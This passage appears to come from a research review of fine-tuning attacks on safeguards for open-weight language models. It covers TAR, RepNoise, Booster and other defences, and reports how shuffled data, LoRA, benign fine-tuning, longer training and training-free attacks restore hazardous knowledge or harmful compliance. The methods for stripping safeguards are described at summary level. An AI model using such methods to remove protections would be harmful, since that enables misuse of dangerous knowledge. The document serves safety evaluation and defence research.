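The choice of L_TR matters too. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it spike in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens worked better, keeping the attacker's loss high for the whole simulated attack.

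### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The table gives accuracy for the biology version. WMDP is a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Safeguard | General knowledge, before attacks | WMDP, before attacks | WMDP, average after attacks |
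|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The attacks restored 86% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 17% of what TAR had removed. However, TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points. A version of TAR for refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

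Average accuracy after attacks can hide a serious weakness. If 26 of 28 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and the other two raise it to 65%, the average is only 28%. The safeguard looks successful, but an attacker needs only one of the two attacks that worked. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in TAR's results. In the version they examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks used the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the safeguard.

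That version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The current one claims hundreds.

### Small changes that reversed the verdict

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and a second defence, Representation Noising (RepNoise). They used the models that the developers had released and mostly the kinds of attack that the developers claimed each defence could resist. RepNoise trains a model to make its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

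Random variation was enough to break both defences. The original RepNoise test always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run was about as harmful as an attack on the unprotected model. They also repeated three attacks on TAR that had originally reached at most about 45% on WMDP. The highest-scoring of five runs exceeded 60% for each attack.

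The same attacks also succeeded more consistently against both defences when run with a widely used training library instead of the developers' own code. Attacks on TAR were also more consistent when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start and was lowered later.

Qi and colleagues found that the TAR-protected model produced extremely large gradients in the first few steps of an attack. They suspect that these caused huge weight updates, which damaged the model and made the attack look unsuccessful. This would explain why the schedule matters, since a gentler start avoids the damage. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to prevent such large early gradients, but the released model's resistance evidently still depended on them to some extent.

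Qi and colleagues recovered some of the knowledge from the first released version of TAR without any fine-tuning. Its score on WMDP rose from about 25% to over 45% when they put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the answer from the full reply. TAR's developers had meanwhile found biology text in the data meant to preserve general knowledge. A second version, trained without that text, did not have this weakness, but it often gave garbled replies to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?".

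Finally, Qi and colleagues changed the training data. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text whose content it was meant to retain, which should have taught it nothing hazardous, largely restored its score on WMDP. The RepNoise model answered harmful questions again after training on 100 harmless examples. Qi and colleagues conclude that the defences had hidden the information rather than removed it, as had happened with circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

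They also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The second version of TAR scored 4.8% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. Protecting one kind of knowledge had also weakened the model's ordinary refusals. It complied with 18.8% of one set of harmful requests unrelated to biology, up from 4.3%.

### Fifteen defences and a longer attack

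While Qi and colleagues varied the details of the attack, Zloczower and colleagues mainly varied its length. They first classified fifteen defences by aim. Twelve aim for what they call anchoring, which means stopping the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three aim for self-destruction, where the model may learn the behaviour but should lose its general abilities in the process.

They also sorted the defences by the form of their training loss. In the table, L_align is the usual loss for a safe and useful model, L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks and L_h is the loss on harmful answers.

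| Loss | What it protects | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| max over δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) | A limited region around the released weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| L_align − βL_h + αR_purge | The scrambled activations present at release | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is θ after a simulated attack | The path of a short attack | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
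| L_align + L_couple | A trained link between harmful learning and loss of ability | SEAM, SDD |

KT-IPA combines two forms, and LoX achieves a result similar to the rest of its group without training. R is a penalty that differs by method. For example, Booster penalises the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step of harmful training, and CTRAP trains the model to output a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue after such a step. SEAM trains the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks to point in opposite directions, so that improving at one makes the model worse at the other.

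Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four forms share a weakness, because each assumes the attacker is limited in some way and nothing enforces that limit after release.

Passing a short fine-tuning test is weak evidence that a model would pass a longer one. Suppose harmful behaviour returns once the weights come within a distance of 1 of some harmful setting, and each step of an attack covers 1% of the remaining distance. A model that starts at a distance of 10 is still 5.3 away after 64 steps, so it passes a 64-step test, but it fails after 230 steps. If the developer moves the model twice as far away, to a distance of 20, the attacker needs only 69 more steps, or 299 in total. Real training is much less regular than this example.

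Zloczower and colleagues also tested five defences besides SAM-unlearning (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) against the same attacks on the same four chat models. They measured harmfulness at 21 points during each 3,375-step run. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model finished at 0.528.

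Harmfulness increased in all 72 runs, but the increase ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so some of the changes were very small. VAA, which trains the model to stay safe when its weights shift slightly, kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But before the attack, the protected Zephyr answered only 42.5% of the researchers' general test questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the unprotected one. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.241 by the end of the strongest attack, while general accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, which would leave the attacker with a poor model.

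Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of these defences delay an attack instead of preventing it, but their curves suggest that many barely delay it. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first of three passes through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model. Those defences failed before the extra training began, which is better evidence that they were weak than that longer training wore them down. The curves also don't show when a model left its protected region, so they are consistent with the proposed explanation but don't test it directly. Each run used a single random seed, and none of the six defences was of RepNoise's type.

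### The same attacks for every defence

TAMPERBENCH, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, gives a broader comparison because it searches for each attack's most damaging settings. They tested 21 models, including five with published defences, against nine attacks. Two attacks used benign fine-tuning, six used fine-tuning on harmful data, and one altered the model's internal activations without changing its weights.

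At least one attack raised every model above 0.74 on the harmfulness scale with little loss of general ability. Benign fine-tuning did much less damage than malicious fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness score was 0.35 after the benign attacks and 0.85 after the malicious ones. CRL, a defence that extends circuit breaking, lowered the average after benign attacks to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks stayed at 0.85.

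TAR did best of the five published models in the worst case, reducing the highest score by 0.12. But the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one. Eight points of that loss came from failing to follow the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves, using the settings from the original papers, and applied each to three models. The results fall into three groups:

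- **Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD** left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- **TAR** reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but had no effect on the other two models.
- **T-Vaccine and CTRL** cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet harmfulness after the attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

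The suite's limit on lost ability doesn't capture this kind of damage, because it is measured from the protected model's score. The suite allows an attack to lower MMLU-Pro by at most 10%. If a defence has reduced that score to 18%, an attacked model that scores 17% counts as having kept its abilities. Harmfulness scores for a badly damaged model are therefore hard to compare with those for an intact one.

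Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that TAR and SEAM could also fail against simple attacks that involve no training. They propose a defence called ART, which follows TAR's idea by simulating one of these attacks during training. On a small Gemma model, ART reduced that attack's success rate from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% on top of SEAM, and from 76% to 55% on top of TAR. The model with ART alone also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

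On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. Combining ART with TAR lowered the success rate to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for the simulated method. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that no defence they tested brought harmfulness back to the level of an unattacked model.

### What a claim of durability has to state

A claim that a safeguard is "resistant to fine-tuning" means little unless it specifies who is doing the fine-tuning, how much of it, and on what data. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating is understood to mean only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

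A comparable claim for a model would have three parts:

- **The attacker:** which methods the claim covers. TAR looked strong against full-parameter fine-tuning and weak against LoRA, so a claim that omits the method could mislead in either direction.
- **The budget:** how many training steps, and how many attempts. If an attack works in one run out of five, an attacker who tries it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success.
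- **The data:** what the attacker trains on. Resistance to hazardous text says little if ordinary text also restores the knowledge.

The result to report is the worst one within those limits, together with the abilities the defence cost compared with the unprotected model.

These details matter more for open-weight models. A company that hosts a model can respond to a new attack by adding a filter, retraining the model or withdrawing it. Developers can't change or recall weights that others have downloaded, so the safeguards also have to withstand attacks that nobody had thought of at release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) observes that there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to compromise them. Its review of public disclosures found no sign that leading developers thoroughly test what their open models can do once the safeguards are removed.

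That test should matter more than the strength of the safeguard when deciding whether to publish a model. If a model would be too dangerous to release without its refusals, the present evidence doesn't justify relying on TAR or a similar defence to make its release safe. Filtering the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, gives a better reason for confidence because it leaves less knowledge for fine-tuning to restore.

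### When a higher cost is worth having

A safeguard that a determined expert can remove may still stop someone with less skill or patience. TAR made some attacks unreliable, and a person who tries one standard recipe and gets a broken model may give up. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences can make attacks harder in some cases, even though they fail in the worst case.

The best evidence that safeguards can be trained to resist fine-tuning comes from a weaker attack in TAMPERBENCH, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, instead of using the defaults. Booster lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The TAR version lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full attack, the same defences left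 harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

An attack of this size resembles what could happen by accident if a company briefly fine-tuned a model on customer conversations without noticing that a few were harmful. The company isn't trying to remove the safeguard, so it won't repeat the run until the safeguard fails. A defence that withstands an attack of this size could prevent many such accidents.

The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because one person who removes the safeguard can upload the altered model, and everyone else then only has to download it. Making the safeguard harder to remove delays the first such upload, and how much that helps depends on how long the delay lasts.

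The defence also makes the protected model perform worse for every user. Even with the better settings, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 percentage points, from about 45%. Users who notice such a loss can choose a different open model with no added protection.
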